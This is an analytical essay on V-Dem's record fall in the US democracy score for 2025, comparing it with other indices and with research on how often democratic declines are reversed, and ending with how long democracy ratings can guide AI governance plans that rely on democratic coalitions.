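The decline began before 2025. The LDI fell from 0.85 to 0.73 during Trump's first term. Under Joe Biden it recovered only part of that loss, then fell by 0.04 in 2024. Nord and colleagues think the likely reasons for the 2024 drop include Trump's campaign threats to cancel broadcasting licenses and *Washington Post* owner Jeff Bezos's decision to stop the paper from endorsing Kamala Harris. These are weaker grounds for a lower score than what followed in 2025, since a candidate has no power over licenses and an owner may have his own reasons for not endorsing anyone.

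The losses were very uneven:

| Component | 2023 or 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative constraints on the executive | 0.86 | 0.61 | −29% |
| Freedom of expression | 0.94 | 0.73 | −22% |
| Civil rights and equality before the law | 0.94 | 0.82 | −13% |
| Judicial constraints on the executive | 0.90 | 0.84 | −7% |
| Freedom of association | 0.94 | 0.91 | −3% |
| Clean elections, suffrage, elected officials | no change | no change | 0 |

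Legislative constraints fell by 29 percent according to Nord and colleagues' figures, the largest loss in the table, though they describe it as one-third. On V-Dem's scale from 0 to 4, the score for oversight of the executive fell from 3.2 in 2023 to 1.4 in 2025, and the score for whether Congress investigates wrongdoing in practice fell from 3.7 to 2.3. During 2025, the administration canceled or redirected money that Congress had approved, and Trump fired inspectors general at 17 or more agencies. He signed 225 executive orders while Congress passed 49 laws, most of them minor.

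Ordinary party loyalty explains part of this fall. In 2023 and 2024, a Republican House faced a Democratic president and had a strong incentive to investigate him. In 2025, Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers, and parties rarely investigate their own presidents vigorously. But the 2025 score is the lowest in over 100 years, a period that includes many years of one-party control, so ordinary party loyalty cannot explain all of the fall.

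Congress and the courts account for only part of the fall in the LDI. The EDI also fell, from 0.84 to 0.74 in 2025, almost entirely because of lower scores for freedom of expression. Putting the published figures into V-Dem's formula suggests that the EDI and the liberal component each contributed roughly half of the LDI's fall. The LDI would have dropped to about 0.66 if only the liberal component had fallen, and to about 0.65 if only the EDI had.

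The 2025 score is the same as the 1965 score, but for different reasons. American democracy scored poorly in the early 1960s mainly because Southern states kept Black citizens from voting. The suffrage score has not changed for more than 50 years, and the recent losses come from greater presidential power and pressure on critics. Nord and colleagues also make this point, though the comparison with 1965 is the finding most likely to appear in headlines.

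### How the speed compares with other declines

Since 2000, the only larger one-year falls in the LDI came from five military coups and the Tunisian president's seizure of power, so no other elected government in that period has lowered its country's score this much in one year without some kind of coup.

Nord and colleagues also compare the United States with the best-known cases of executive aggrandizement. A fall of the same size took more than four years under Viktor Orbán in Hungary, eight years under Aleksandar Vučić in Serbia, and about a decade each under Narendra Modi in India and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey.

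The comparison is a fair measure of speed but a poor guide to how far the decline will go. Hungary's score eventually fell by 0.45, about twice the American loss so far. In the five military coups, soldiers removed elected governments, whereas American voters could still vote theirs out.

The four V-Dem principal investigators who commented on Nord and colleagues' report complain of "inflated language" and say it overstates some of its conclusions about global decline. But they accept its main finding about the United States, calling the American fall the "big story" of the year and attributing it mostly to weaker media freedom and Congress's failure to hold the executive accountable.

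Their complaint does fit some of the report's prose. When the Supreme Court struck down Trump's tariffs, he imposed a new 10 percent tariff under a different law. Nord and colleagues describe this as in effect circumventing the court. Governments that lose under one law often try another, which is hard to equate with defying a ruling. Nord and colleagues wrote such passages to explain the experts' scores, and the scores do not depend on them.

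### Why Freedom House recorded a smaller fall

Freedom House still rates the United States Free. The country's score has fallen 12 points since 2005, from 93 to 81, and only a quarter of that drop came in 2025.

The indices had moved in different directions before. In *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy*, Wike (2026) compares three of them for the Pew Research Center. Between 2006 and 2013, the LDI rose from 0.80 to 0.85, while Freedom House's score slipped from 93 to 92 and the Economist Intelligence Unit's from 8.22 to 8.11 out of 10. Because this happened even in a fairly quiet period, small movements in any one index deserve little weight. V-Dem and Freedom House have both recorded substantial declines since then.

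International IDEA is harder to compare because it rates representation, rights, the rule of law and participation but doesn't combine them into one score.

The largest reason for the gap between V-Dem and Freedom House is how they combine their component scores. Freedom House adds up its points, so a country's loss in one area doesn't reduce its points in others. V-Dem both adds and multiplies, so weaker courts or a less free press also reduce the credit a country gets for its elections.

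A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose V-Dem had taken a plain average of the eight components in the table above. (This requires an estimate for the three that did not change. Full marks for suffrage and elected officials, and about 0.90 for clean elections, are consistent with the published EDI.)

| Way of scoring | Before | 2025 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem's LDI | 0.79 | 0.57 | 28% |
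| Plain average of the same eight components | 0.93 | 0.85 | 9% |
| Freedom House | 84 | 81 | 4% |

The comparison is approximate because the V-Dem rows start in 2023 or 2024 and the Freedom House row starts in 2024. Even so, applying a simpler formula to V-Dem's own judgments removes most of the gap.

V-Dem has a good argument for multiplying. A fair vote count is worth less to citizens who could not hear criticism of the government, or whose representatives do not check the winner. But reasonable people differ about the choice of formula, and the size of the fall depends on it, so a 28 percent fall in the LDI does not mean that Americans have lost 28 percent of their democracy.

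Some of the remaining disagreement arises because the indices cover different things. Legislative constraints make up a third of V-Dem's liberal component, so the collapse of congressional oversight has a large effect on the US score. Freedom House spreads its 100 points over 25 questions, several of them about topics such as freedom of movement and property rights. If one of those 25 questions had matched V-Dem's question on executive oversight exactly, a fall from 3.2 to 1.4 would have lowered the US score by about 2 points out of 100.

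Freedom House scores in whole points, which may also have hidden some modest declines. The United States would have to lose at least nine more points for its status to change to Partly Free, and nine would be enough only if they came from certain parts of the score.

The two organizations disagree less than their headlines imply. V-Dem's components are more useful for judging whether checks on the president have weakened, while Freedom House's total is a better guide to how much freedom Americans still have overall, compared with people in other countries.

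### What surveys of political scientists add

Both organizations publish once a year. Bright Line Watch, a group that monitors American democracy, asks political scientists several times a year to rate it from 0 to 100, which makes it possible to follow their opinions more closely. Its latest survey, Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), had 568 respondents:

| Survey | Experts' average rating |
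|---|---|
| November 2024 | 67 |
| February 2025 | 55 |
| April 2025 | 53 |
| September 2025 | 54 |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | 58 |
| February to March 2026 | 57 |
| July 2026 | 60 |

Most of the fall came within weeks of Trump's inauguration, but by July 2026 the experts' rating had recovered half of the loss. It was then about equal to its low in his first term (61) and still below its low under Biden (66).

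The trend in Bright Line Watch's US ratings is more informative than their level. In recent surveys its experts gave Mexico 60 and Poland 63, roughly the same as the United States, whereas V-Dem classifies Mexico as an autocracy and ranks Poland well above the United States. Bright Line Watch has no statistical model to make ratings of different countries comparable, and specialists in American politics may know much less about Mexico.

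The July survey also asked experts to choose a description of the American system. Fifty-five percent chose free and fair elections with only moderate checks on power, which is close to V-Dem's classification. Another 41 percent chose unfair elections with weak checks, which is close to what Levitsky and Way mean by competitive authoritarianism. Only 3 percent thought the checks were strong. Political scientists agree that checks have weakened but are divided over whether elections are still fair.

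### Do raters have a grudge?

Most of the people who produce these ratings are academics, and the Trump administration has frozen research money and pressured universities, including their own employers. According to Nord and colleagues, 61 percent of V-Dem's experts were born or live in the country they rate, so many of those rating the United States probably have a personal stake. They may also know more than outsiders about some of the events, particularly those that affect academic freedom.

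Some evidence suggests that mood affects American ratings. Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* describes a survey that was under way around New Year 2026. The first ratings averaged 60, but ratings fell within days after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The drop looks at least partly like a reaction to the news, since the operation did nothing to American elections, courts or newspapers. However, an expert could reasonably see it as relevant to democracy because the president had acted without Congress.

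Bright Line Watch has also found that experts' forecasts of harmful events tend to be too pessimistic, and it now publishes a version that corrects for this. Ratings of the past are unreliable too, at least among the public. Democrats now rate American democracy in 2017 at 63, but they rated it 56 at the time. If V-Dem's experts also remember earlier years as better than they rated them at the time, any old scores they revise will go up, and the fall since then will look steeper.

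Other evidence counts against the idea that experts lowered their ratings out of general hostility to the administration. Hostile experts would have marked everything down, but V-Dem's score for freedom of association fell by only 0.03 and its score for judicial constraints by 0.06. The steady election scores are not evidence either way, because experts did not rate those questions in 2025. Experts surveyed by Bright Line Watch raised their ratings while Trump was still in office. About 80 percent of them called the Supreme Court's decision upholding birthright citizenship good for democracy, and 81 percent thought American elections were free of pervasive fraud and manipulation, compared with 62 percent of Democrats and 25 percent of Republicans.

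Marquardt and colleagues' results suggest that a typically pessimistic V-Dem expert records a decline about 0.03 larger than a neutral expert would. The American score fell by 0.18 in one year, so bias would have to be six times as strong among those who rate the United States to explain all of it. But Marquardt and colleagues used ratings made before Trump's second term, so they could not measure any effect of the pressure on universities. V-Dem could test for one by comparing scores from experts at American universities with those from experts abroad. Until it does, the safest reading is that bias could have added a few hundredths to the American decline but is unlikely to have produced most of it.

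### Why V-Dem called the midterms decisive

V-Dem's experts rate most features of elections only in election years, so the 2025 score used their judgment of the 2024 election, which Nord and colleagues call free and fair. The November 2026 midterms gave the experts their first chance to rate elections held under Trump's second administration.

Nord and colleagues saw reasons for concern. The Justice Department had asked nearly every state for its voter lists and election records and had sued 24 that refused. FBI agents had searched an election warehouse in Fulton County, Georgia, the center of Trump's false claims about the 2020 result. In March 2025 Trump had ordered, without congressional approval, new proof-of-citizenship rules and limits on voting by mail, although courts blocked many of the provisions. About 40 percent of election officials had left their posts since 2020.

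Ninety-four percent of the experts surveyed in July were confident that their own state would count votes as voters intended, and 82 percent were confident about the country as a whole. Experts and forecasters thought it extremely unlikely that anyone would block the certification of results on grounds of fraud or foreign interference. But only 4 percent of experts thought that district boundaries did not favor one party.

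The United States also voted without its usual observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which had observed 12 American federal elections since 2002. In September, the OSCE's election office, ODIHR (2026), announced that, for the first time since then, the OSCE had not been invited. All OSCE members, including the United States, promised in 1990 to invite one another's observers. The White House responded that Americans can oversee their own elections, according to *White House defends excluding OSCE observers at U.S. midterms* (Heilprin, 2026).

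Refusing outside observers makes official complaints about biased foreign assessments less persuasive and deprives V-Dem's experts of a detailed, independent account of how the vote was run. American elections still have many domestic safeguards, including party observers, courts and local reporters.

### What happened in November 2026

Democrats won at least 258 of the 435 House seats, their largest majority since 1992, according to PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026). In March they had held 214 seats to the Republicans' 218, according to Verfassungsblog. Two months before the vote, the German Marshall Fund's *The US Midterm Elections Enter the Homestretch* (2026) had suggested that gerrymandering might limit Democratic gains to 15 or 20 seats, less than half of what they gained.

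States certify elections, each with its own steps and deadlines (News From The States, *The election is over. What's supposed to happen next for Congress?*, 2026). This makes the process slow, but it also means that nobody can halt it nationwide by taking over a single office. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, concluded in *The Midterm Election Strengthened Democracy and Showed the Limits of Subversion Tactics* (2026) that voters had overcome attempts to subvert the election and improved the chances of a fair one in 2028. The think tank sympathizes with the winning side, so its verdict carries less weight than an observer mission's would have.

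Several political scientists reached similar conclusions. Frances Lee of Princeton predicted in September that the midterms would follow the normal American pattern, in which voters punish an unpopular president's party, and called her view "falsifiable optimism". In *What the midterm showed about American democracy* (Sides and Lee 2026), an interview published after the vote, she said she had been too cautious. Turnout was the second highest for a midterm in more than a century, and Republicans were unable to build a "firewall" out of new district maps. Lee deserves some credit for making her prediction before the vote and saying what would have proved her wrong. *American democracy was a big winner in the midterms* (Langfitt 2026) reported the same view from other political scientists.

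Michael McFaul, a Stanford political scientist and former ambassador to Russia, made the strongest claim the day after the vote. In *Democracy in America Bent but Did Not Break* (2026), he counted the Senate and the governorships among the Democratic victories and wrote that any further attempt by Trump to undermine democratic institutions would fail. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one election. Trump will remain president and control the Justice Department until January 2029, and he has often acted without Congress. He also ordered a Justice Department probe over impeachment threats, according to CBS News' *2026 midterm election live updates as Trump orders DOJ probe* (2026).

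Others were more guarded. *Democrats Won. Democracy Still Hasn't* (Bacon, 2026) argues that Democrats won despite antidemocratic barriers that will remain in place. Raw Story's *Expert shares disturbing warning about GOP's midterm wipeout* (2026) quotes Princeton sociologist Kim Scheppele's warning that in countries with a similar history "everybody falls back".

Bacon's objection matters more for the ratings. A ruling party can have an advantage and still lose in a landslide if the swing against it is larger, and the same maps and frightened donors could decide a closer election. Still, the worst fears of early 2026 did not come true. The government held the election, the opposition ran nationwide, and the president's party lost heavily.

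### How the next scores could move

V-Dem's scores for 2026 are due in March 2027. A good election may raise the American score less than many readers will expect. The clean elections score carried over from 2024 was probably about 0.90 already, so it has little room to rise and much more room to fall. V-Dem's formula gives these rough effects, each on the assumption that nothing else changes:

| Change from 2025 | Effect on the LDI |
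|---|---|
| Clean elections score rises by 0.05 | +0.02 |
| Clean elections score falls by 0.10 | −0.04 |
| Freedom of expression regains half of its loss since 2023 | +0.05 |
| Legislative constraints return to their 2024 level | +0.05 |

The midterms mattered mainly as a risk to the LDI, because a stolen or violent election could have pushed it well below 0.57, while a fair one leaves it roughly unchanged.

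Experts might even lower the clean elections score somewhat, given the pressure on officials. Other events of 2026 could raise or lower the scores. Federal agents killed two citizens in Minneapolis in January, which could lower the scores for civil liberties. The Supreme Court let presidents dismiss the heads of independent agencies and narrowed the Voting Rights Act, but it also ruled against Trump on tariffs, birthright citizenship and his attempt to remove a Federal Reserve governor.

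Bright Line Watch's next survey will probably show a reaction to the midterms sooner. In August, forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus expected the experts' rating to fall to 51 by the end of the year. That forecast now looks too low, because the experts' ratings rose after the fairly contested state elections of November 2025, and the midterms were a much larger test.

The biggest possible gain would first appear in the scores for 2027, which V-Dem will publish in 2028. The new House does not sit until January 2027, so for nearly all of 2026 V-Dem's experts will be rating the same Republican Congress that they marked down in 2025. CBS News' *Democrats retake House majority after 4 years* (2026) reported that the change of control sets up a clash with the administration over oversight. If the new majority investigates vigorously and the legislative score returns to its 2024 level,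 the liberal component would rise from 0.75 to about 0.83, above the 0.8 that V-Dem requires of a liberal democracy.

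## How often declines are reversed

A recovery in the American scores would have many precedents. Nord and colleagues estimate that countries have reversed roughly 70 percent of the declines in the current wave. This is compatible with the finding that most declining democracies break down, because many of them lose democracy and regain it within a few years. Researchers disagree about how long such recoveries last.

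### What counts as a U-turn

The 70 percent figure comes from a study of every U-turn since 1900 by Marina Nord, a political scientist at V-Dem, and four colleagues. The decline and recovery must each be large enough to count as an episode under V-Dem's rules, and the recovery must begin within five years of the decline's end. Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024), in *When Autocratization is Reversed*, admit that the five-year limit is arbitrary, but they chose it because most countries hold an election in that time and because a much later recovery probably has little to do with the original decline.

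A U-turn does not have to be complete. Nord and her co-authors treat a country as having regained its earlier level if its EDI ends within 0.1 of where it began. Some countries end up higher than that and a few end up lower. The 2024 working paper covers the years to 2022, and the published article (2025) adds another year:

| | Working paper | Published article |
|---|---|---|
| U-turns since 1900 | 98 | 102 |
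| Share of declines reversed since 1900 | 48% | 52% |
| Share of declines reversed in the last 30 years or so | 70% | 73% |
| Share of U-turns that regained or passed the earlier level | 93% | 90% |

Countries now reverse a larger share of declines than they used to. In the working paper's data, they reversed 66 of 158 declines (42 percent) before the current wave and 32 of 46 (70 percent) since the mid-1990s. Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues suggest that foreign support kept many autocrats in power during the Cold War. They also conclude that new autocracies are harder to consolidate than scholars had assumed. Levitsky and Way gave the same difficulty as a reason for democracy's resilience.

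### What the 70 percent leaves out

The 46 recent declines include only those that had ended by 2022, and another 40 were still under way. If none of those 40 were reversed, the share of declines reversed would be 32 of 86, or 37 percent. Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues calculate that about 28 of the 40 would be reversed if the 70 percent rate held, but declines still going after many years may be harder to reverse than those that ended quickly.

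V-Dem's rules also bias recent data toward recoveries. A sharp rise in the score ends a decline at once, but a decline that levels off takes five years to count as finished, so recoveries tend to enter the count sooner than consolidated autocracies do. Of the eleven declines that left V-Dem's list in the 2026 report, only the one in Mauritius had become a U-turn, although South Korea and Gabon were close.

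The figure also covers autocracies. Only 44 of the 98 U-turns in the working paper began in a democracy. An autocracy that becomes harsher and then returns to its previous level counts as a full recovery. Thailand, for example, has been an autocracy throughout its current U-turn. Nord and colleagues call Tunisia's U-turn "technical" because the country's score rose when elections resumed after the president seized power, even though most parties boycotted them.

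Many of the older cases provide little evidence about elected leaders who weaken democracy. Several European countries made U-turns in the 1940s because Nazi Germany occupied them and the Allies then liberated them.

### How democracies break down and come back

Of the 44 U-turns that began in a democracy, 39 included a breakdown. Almost all of those countries became democracies again. V-Dem's policy brief *U-Turns – The Hope for Democratic Resilience* (2025), by Nord and Lindberg, gives figures for democracies alone. They imply roughly the following outcomes for the 49 declines that began in democracies after 1993 and had a known result by 2023:

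| Outcome | Declines | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy never broke down | 8 | 16% |
| Democracy broke down and returned in a U-turn | about 22 | 45% |
| Democracy broke down and did not return in a U-turn | about 19 | 39% |

(Nord and Lindberg put the middle share at 42 percent, so they may have used a slightly different total.)

About 30 of the 49 countries, or 61 percent, were therefore democracies at the end of the process, even though most had stopped being democracies along the way. During three years without democracy, a government can jail opponents and replace judges, and the harm may remain after the country's score has recovered.

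### The argument that resilience is a myth

*The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) examined whether such recoveries last. It found that nearly 90 percent of countries that had gone from democracy to autocracy and back since 1994 did not keep their restored level of democracy for even five years.

Researchers give several reasons why democracies may struggle to recover from a decline. Even a short period of authoritarian rule has lasting effects, partly because repressive laws can outlast the government that passed them. New leaders have an incentive to keep the extra powers their predecessors took. Foreign governments have also become more tolerant of authoritarian rule. If the end of the Cold War helped raise the reversal rate from 42 to 70 percent, less favorable international conditions could lower it again.

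The two studies measure different things, though *Can America recover from Trump?* (2025), an article in Vox, describes their conclusions as seemingly opposite. Nord and her co-authors record how high a country's score has climbed when its recovery ends, while Bianchi and his co-authors check whether the score is still at that level five years later.

Argentina, which Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues use to illustrate their method, shows how much this matters. It made three full recoveries in 25 years, and each ended in a coup two years later:

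| U-turn | EDI before | Low point | EDI after | Next coup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1960 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 1962 |
| 1962–1964 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 1966 |
| 1966–1974 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 1976 |

Argentina's return to democracy in 1983 has lasted more than forty years, but it does not count as a U-turn because the recovery began six years after the decline ended. The method does count three other recoveries in Argentina, all of which failed.

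V-Dem's recent examples have a mixed record too. In January 2025, Nord and Lindberg cited the Maldives and Zambia as democracies that had recovered, and Brazil, Poland and the United States as ones that had avoided breakdown. By the end of that year, Zambia was an autocracy again, the Maldives was declining again, and the United States had suffered its largest recorded decline.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the critics' 90 percent figure. V-Dem dates the end of a recovery to the last year the score rose, so if the critics used the same dates, they started from a high point, after which some drop is almost inevitable. A country's score can also fall while the country remains a democracy, as in the Maldives. And a study limited to countries where democracy broke down leaves out Brazil and Poland, which reversed their declines while they were still democracies.

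In the 2026 report, Nord and colleagues cite the critique and accept part of it. They write that Zambia shows "how fragile U-turns can be" but still count it as a U-turn.

Combining the two studies suggests that only about 10 of the 49 declines, or 20 percent, ended with democracy either unbroken or fully restored for five years. This assumes that nine in ten of the 22 countries that regained democracy failed to hold their new level, and it is a rough estimate because the studies use different sets of cases. Some of the other countries are still democracies, though of lower quality, which would put the share that stayed democratic at any level between 20 and 61 percent.

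### Five recent recoveries

The scores of five countries that have recently halted a decline show how different the results can be:

| Country | LDI before the recovery | LDI in 2025 | V-Dem category in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | not yet a U-turn | 0.74 | Liberal democracy |
| Brazil | 0.54 in 2022 | 0.70 | Electoral democracy |
| Poland | 0.41 in 2022 | 0.64 | Electoral democracy |
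| Mauritius | 0.35 in 2023 | 0.64 | Electoral democracy |
| Zambia | 0.31 in 2019 | 0.38 | Electoral autocracy |

(The earlier scores come from subtracting V-Dem's recorded improvement from the 2025 score.)

Brazil's decline began with the impeachment of President Dilma Rousseff and sped up under Jair Bolsonaro. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, backed by nine parties, defeated Bolsonaro in 2022 before democracy had broken down. Courts later barred Bolsonaro from office and convicted him of attempting a coup. Brazil's LDI is now slightly higher than the United Kingdom's.

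Poland also avoided breakdown, but its recovery is less complete. A broad coalition under Donald Tusk replaced the Law and Justice party in 2023 and began trying to free state institutions and the media from party control. Two years later Poland's score was still below its 2015 level, and Nord and colleagues report that some of the previous government's legacy has been hard to undo. The introduction to *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (2025), a Review of Democracy interview with Cyr and Cheeseman, treats the future of Polish democracy as uncertain.

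South Korea faced a more sudden threat when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024. The National Assembly voted within hours to lift it and then impeached him, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office. V-Dem downgraded South Korea to an electoral democracy for 2024 but rates it a liberal democracy again for 2025. The country is close to qualifying for its second U-turn.

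Mauritius has made the largest gain of the ten countries now in U-turns. Its government had censored the media and tapped journalists' phones, and V-Dem moved the country into the autocratic side of the grey zone in 2023. Voters replaced that government in 2024, and by 2025 Mauritius was a democracy again. Its score rose by 0.29 in two years, which is unusually fast. Since Freedom House rated the country Free throughout, V-Dem's experts may have exaggerated the fall, the recovery or both.

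Zambia fits the critics' argument best. Edgar Lungu lost the 2021 election to Hakainde Hichilema, and the country became a democracy again in 2022. Hichilema's government then put new pressure on the media and free speech, and V-Dem reclassified Zambia as an autocracy in 2025, after only three years as a democracy. The case is borderline, with an EDI of 0.50.

### Hungary after Orbán

Viktor Orbán's defeat in April 2026 shows that voters can remove a leader after sixteen years, even in a country that V-Dem had classed as an autocracy since 2018. It is too early to tell whether Hungary can regain the democracy it had before him.

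Nord and Lindberg find that no democracy has broken down and returned to its previous level after a decline of more than a decade, with the possible exception of Bolivia. Bolivia became a democracy again in 2021, and in 2025 its voters ended nearly twenty years of rule by one party, but its LDI is still only 0.35.

Hungary's LDI was 0.32 in 2025, down from about 0.77 before its decline began. A gain as large as Poland's so far would raise it to 0.55, and even one as large as Mauritius's would raise it only to 0.61. Returning to the democratic category would be much easier than regaining its earlier LDI, since its EDI of 0.42 needs to rise by less than 0.1 and V-Dem's experts can rate the 2026 election instead of the one in 2022.

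A country could therefore move to a more democratic category before its institutions have recovered. Orbán's election loss does not by itself change who owns the hundreds of news outlets his allies acquired, or replace the loyalists his government hired. Poland has struggled to undo the effects of eight years of one party's rule, and in Hungary one party ruled for twice as long. V-Dem will publish its first scores for Hungary under the new government in March 2027, but it will take longer to judge whether the courts, media and civil service have recovered.

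### What separates reversals from failures

Researchers most often credit independent courts, fair elections, a united opposition and early action with reversing declines. An essay from the European Democracy Hub also credits a professional military. Nord and Lindberg report that election integrity, including the independence of the bodies that run elections, played a role in almost half of the U-turns between 2000 and 2023. Large, sustained protests have often helped but can also provoke more repression. Foreign pressure seems to work only where a strong domestic movement for democracy already exists.

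Leaders' own mistakes can also help opponents reverse a decline, though opponents can't count on them. Nord and Lindberg find that where democracy survives a decline, the leader has typically mismanaged the economy or been caught up in serious corruption, which makes him easier to vote out or impeach.

The speed of successful reversals is weaker evidence for early action than it may seem. In successful cases, countries halted the decline within about four years on average and reversed it within about six, roughly one electoral cycle. But these averages leave out the countries that failed to reverse their declines. If every decline had a 20 percent chance of being reversed each year, however long it had lasted, reversals would still come after five years on average, even though acting early had no special advantage.

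The lack of late recoveries is better evidence. If the chance of reversal stayed at 20 percent a year, about 11 percent of reversals would come after more than ten years. That is about five of the 44 U-turns that began in democracies, but Nord and Lindberg found one at most. Long declines are therefore probably harder to reverse, though part of the difference could still come from coups and wartime occupations, which do their damage quickly and can end just as fast.

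Only some of the recent cases fit the one-cycle rule. Brazil voted Bolsonaro out at the first opportunity, and South Korea removed Yoon before his term ended. But Poland's Law and Justice party won re-election once before it lost, Zambia's decline lasted about a decade, and Hungary's Orbán won three more elections after 2010.

Opposition parties can unite and still lose heavily, as Hungary's main opposition parties did in 2022. Most research on opposition strategy compares a fairly small number of cases. Parties may also find it easier to unite when the government is already unpopular. If so, unity would be only part of the reason they win.

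Nord and Lindberg cite research that legislatures can do very little to stop a decline once it has started, but South Korea's legislature was the first institution to stop martial law. It could do so because the opposition held a majority. A legislature controlled by the president's own party might have done nothing.

### Do the lessons apply to old, rich democracies?

Very few cases are comparable. Of the 32 recent U-turns in the working paper, 21 began in electoral democracies and 10 in electoral autocracies, so at most one began in a liberal democracy. South Korea and Poland are fairly rich, but their democracies date only from the late 1980s. Botswana had been a democracy for more than 50 years when voters ended the ruling party's nearly six decades in power in 2024, but it is much poorer, and its LDI has risen by only 0.08.

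Old, rich democracies tend to have the institutions that researchers associate with recovery. Nord and colleagues expect the Supreme Court and the states to be especially important in the United States, and the 2026 midterms gave voters an early chance to weaken the president's hold on Congress. These are good reasons to think recovery is more likely than in Zambia, but the U-turn data cannot show how much more likely.

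Greece's decline seems to have paused in the past two years, but there has been no recovery so far. The United States came closest in this group to a full recovery, regaining some ground after Trump's first term, but its decline since 2023 has more than erased that gain.

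## How long a democracy rating can be trusted as AI advances

Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) assume that today's democracies will still be democracies when AI is far more powerful. Their supporters want democratic countries to lead in the most capable systems, or to hold them outright, because an autocracy might use them to dominate other countries and make its own rule permanent. These plans rely on particular countries for a long time, and a country that stopped being a democracy would still have the technology and might not recover for years.

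### The case for putting democracies in charge

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a series of essays in June 2024 that superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, would give whoever held it a decisive military advantage. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he compared a lead of one to three years to the technological edge of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, in which the coalition lost 292 soldiers and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. He wanted democratic allies to be far enough ahead to slow down for safety work, which he thought would be possible with a two-year lead but not a two-month one. He favored democracies partly because he did not claim to know the right values and thought democracies could correct their mistakes.

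In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would take charge of superintelligence by about 2027 or 2028. He thought this was necessary "regardless of the Administration", because the alternative was to let private executives control something as dangerous as a nuclear arsenal. He trusted the government because the checks on it, including the courts, the constitution and generals who refuse illegal orders, had held up for hundreds of years.

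Since he wrote this, the US score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index has fallen from 0.79 to 0.57, with the largest loss in Congress's checks on the president. V-Dem still classifies the country as a democracy. But an electoral democracy can have weak courts and a weak legislature, the institutions that would have to restrain a government with superintelligence.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar proposal in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a lead in AI by securing its supply chain, building quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. The coalition would then offer other countries a share of AI's benefits in return for their support. He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies kept the upper hand.

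By January 2026, Amodei was paying more attention to abuse by democracies themselves. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he ranked the Chinese Communist Party as the actor most likely to misuse AI to gain power, followed by democracies with advanced AI and then AI companies like his own. Repression has always required many people, some of whom refuse orders, but AI tools need very few. A democratic government could therefore use them to get around the safeguards that keep it from turning its army or intelligence agencies on its citizens. He added that some of those safeguards were already eroding in some democracies.

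Amodei argued that democracies should use AI for defense in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He would rule out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely. He doubted that existing law was enough, because he thought the US Constitution probably allows the government to record conversations in public places, and AI could use those recordings to infer most citizens' loyalties.

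His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed admitting countries to the coalition only if they adopt safeguards and reject AI-powered repression. The safeguards he suggested include a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home and a requirement that such weapons respond to courts and legislatures. Less democratic countries could join if they met the standards. Judging countries by how they use AI is better than relying on a general rating, because it tests the behavior that matters. But the essay gives no procedure for dealing with a member that stops complying, and the coalition would have difficulty taking back chips and knowledge it had already shared.

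Critics object to the coalition for other reasons. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that a race with China would lead both sides to cut corners on safety and lose control of their AI. He proposes that each country, out of self-interest, ban systems it can't control and allow AI tools that meet national safety standards. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) objects that a closed group can't inspect what happens outside it and that countries with no say in its rules have little reason to obey them. He points out that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections were designed for rivals as well as friends.

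Both critics' alternatives depend less on countries staying democratic, though neither critic's main worry is that a democracy might stop being one. Rules that bind every country still apply after a change of regime, but they are hard to enforce. Ryan concedes that negotiators spent a decade on an inspection system for biological weapons before the United States rejected it in 2001. If nobody can verify that autocracies are complying, the argument for relying on democracies is stronger, and it becomes more important to know how long they will last.

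### From a yearly risk to a chance of lasting decades

If a country faces the same risk h every year, its chance of keeping its status for t years is:

S(t) = (1 − h)^t

The term 1 − h is the chance of getting through one year. To last 30 years, a country has to get through 30 of them in a row, so the formula multiplies that chance by itself 30 times. Three of the yearly rates from earlier sections give very different results:

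| Yearly risk | Event and group | Chance of keeping the status for 10 years | For 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Breakdown in a rich, old democracy, slightly above Treisman's Polity and V-Dem estimates for the United States | 99% | 97% |
| 1% | Breakdown in the same kind of country, at the top of Skeptonomics' plausible range | 90% | 74% |
| 2.3% | Loss of V-Dem's liberal democracy rating among all liberal democracies, 2009–2025 (net of gains) | 79% | 50% |

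The 2.3 percent rate describes a milder event in a broader group of countries. It does not imply that Sweden has a 50 percent chance of becoming an autocracy by the 2050s. The yearly rate of breakdown among all democracies happens to be almost the same, at about 2.4 percent, but most of those breakdowns were in younger and poorer countries.

The formula also gives the length of time a rating remains reliable. Suppose a policy requires at least a 90 percent chance that a country still has its status. If the risk of losing that status is 0.1 percent a year, the rating meets this requirement for about 105 years. At 1 percent it does so for about 10 years, and at 2.3 percent for less than five. The evidence on rich, old democracies does not rule out either of the two lower rates, so a government planning for 30 years can't tell from history alone whether its risk over that period is 3 percent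 or 26 percent.

### Five allies instead of one

A coalition has more ways to fail than a single country. If five countries each have a 74 percent chance of remaining democracies for 30 years, and their risks are independent, the chance that all five do so is 0.74 multiplied by itself five times, or about 22 percent. The same calculation for the other rates gives:

| Yearly risk for each country | All five keep their status for 10 years | For 30 years |
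|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 86% |
| 1% | 61% | 22% |
| 2.3% | 31% | 3% |

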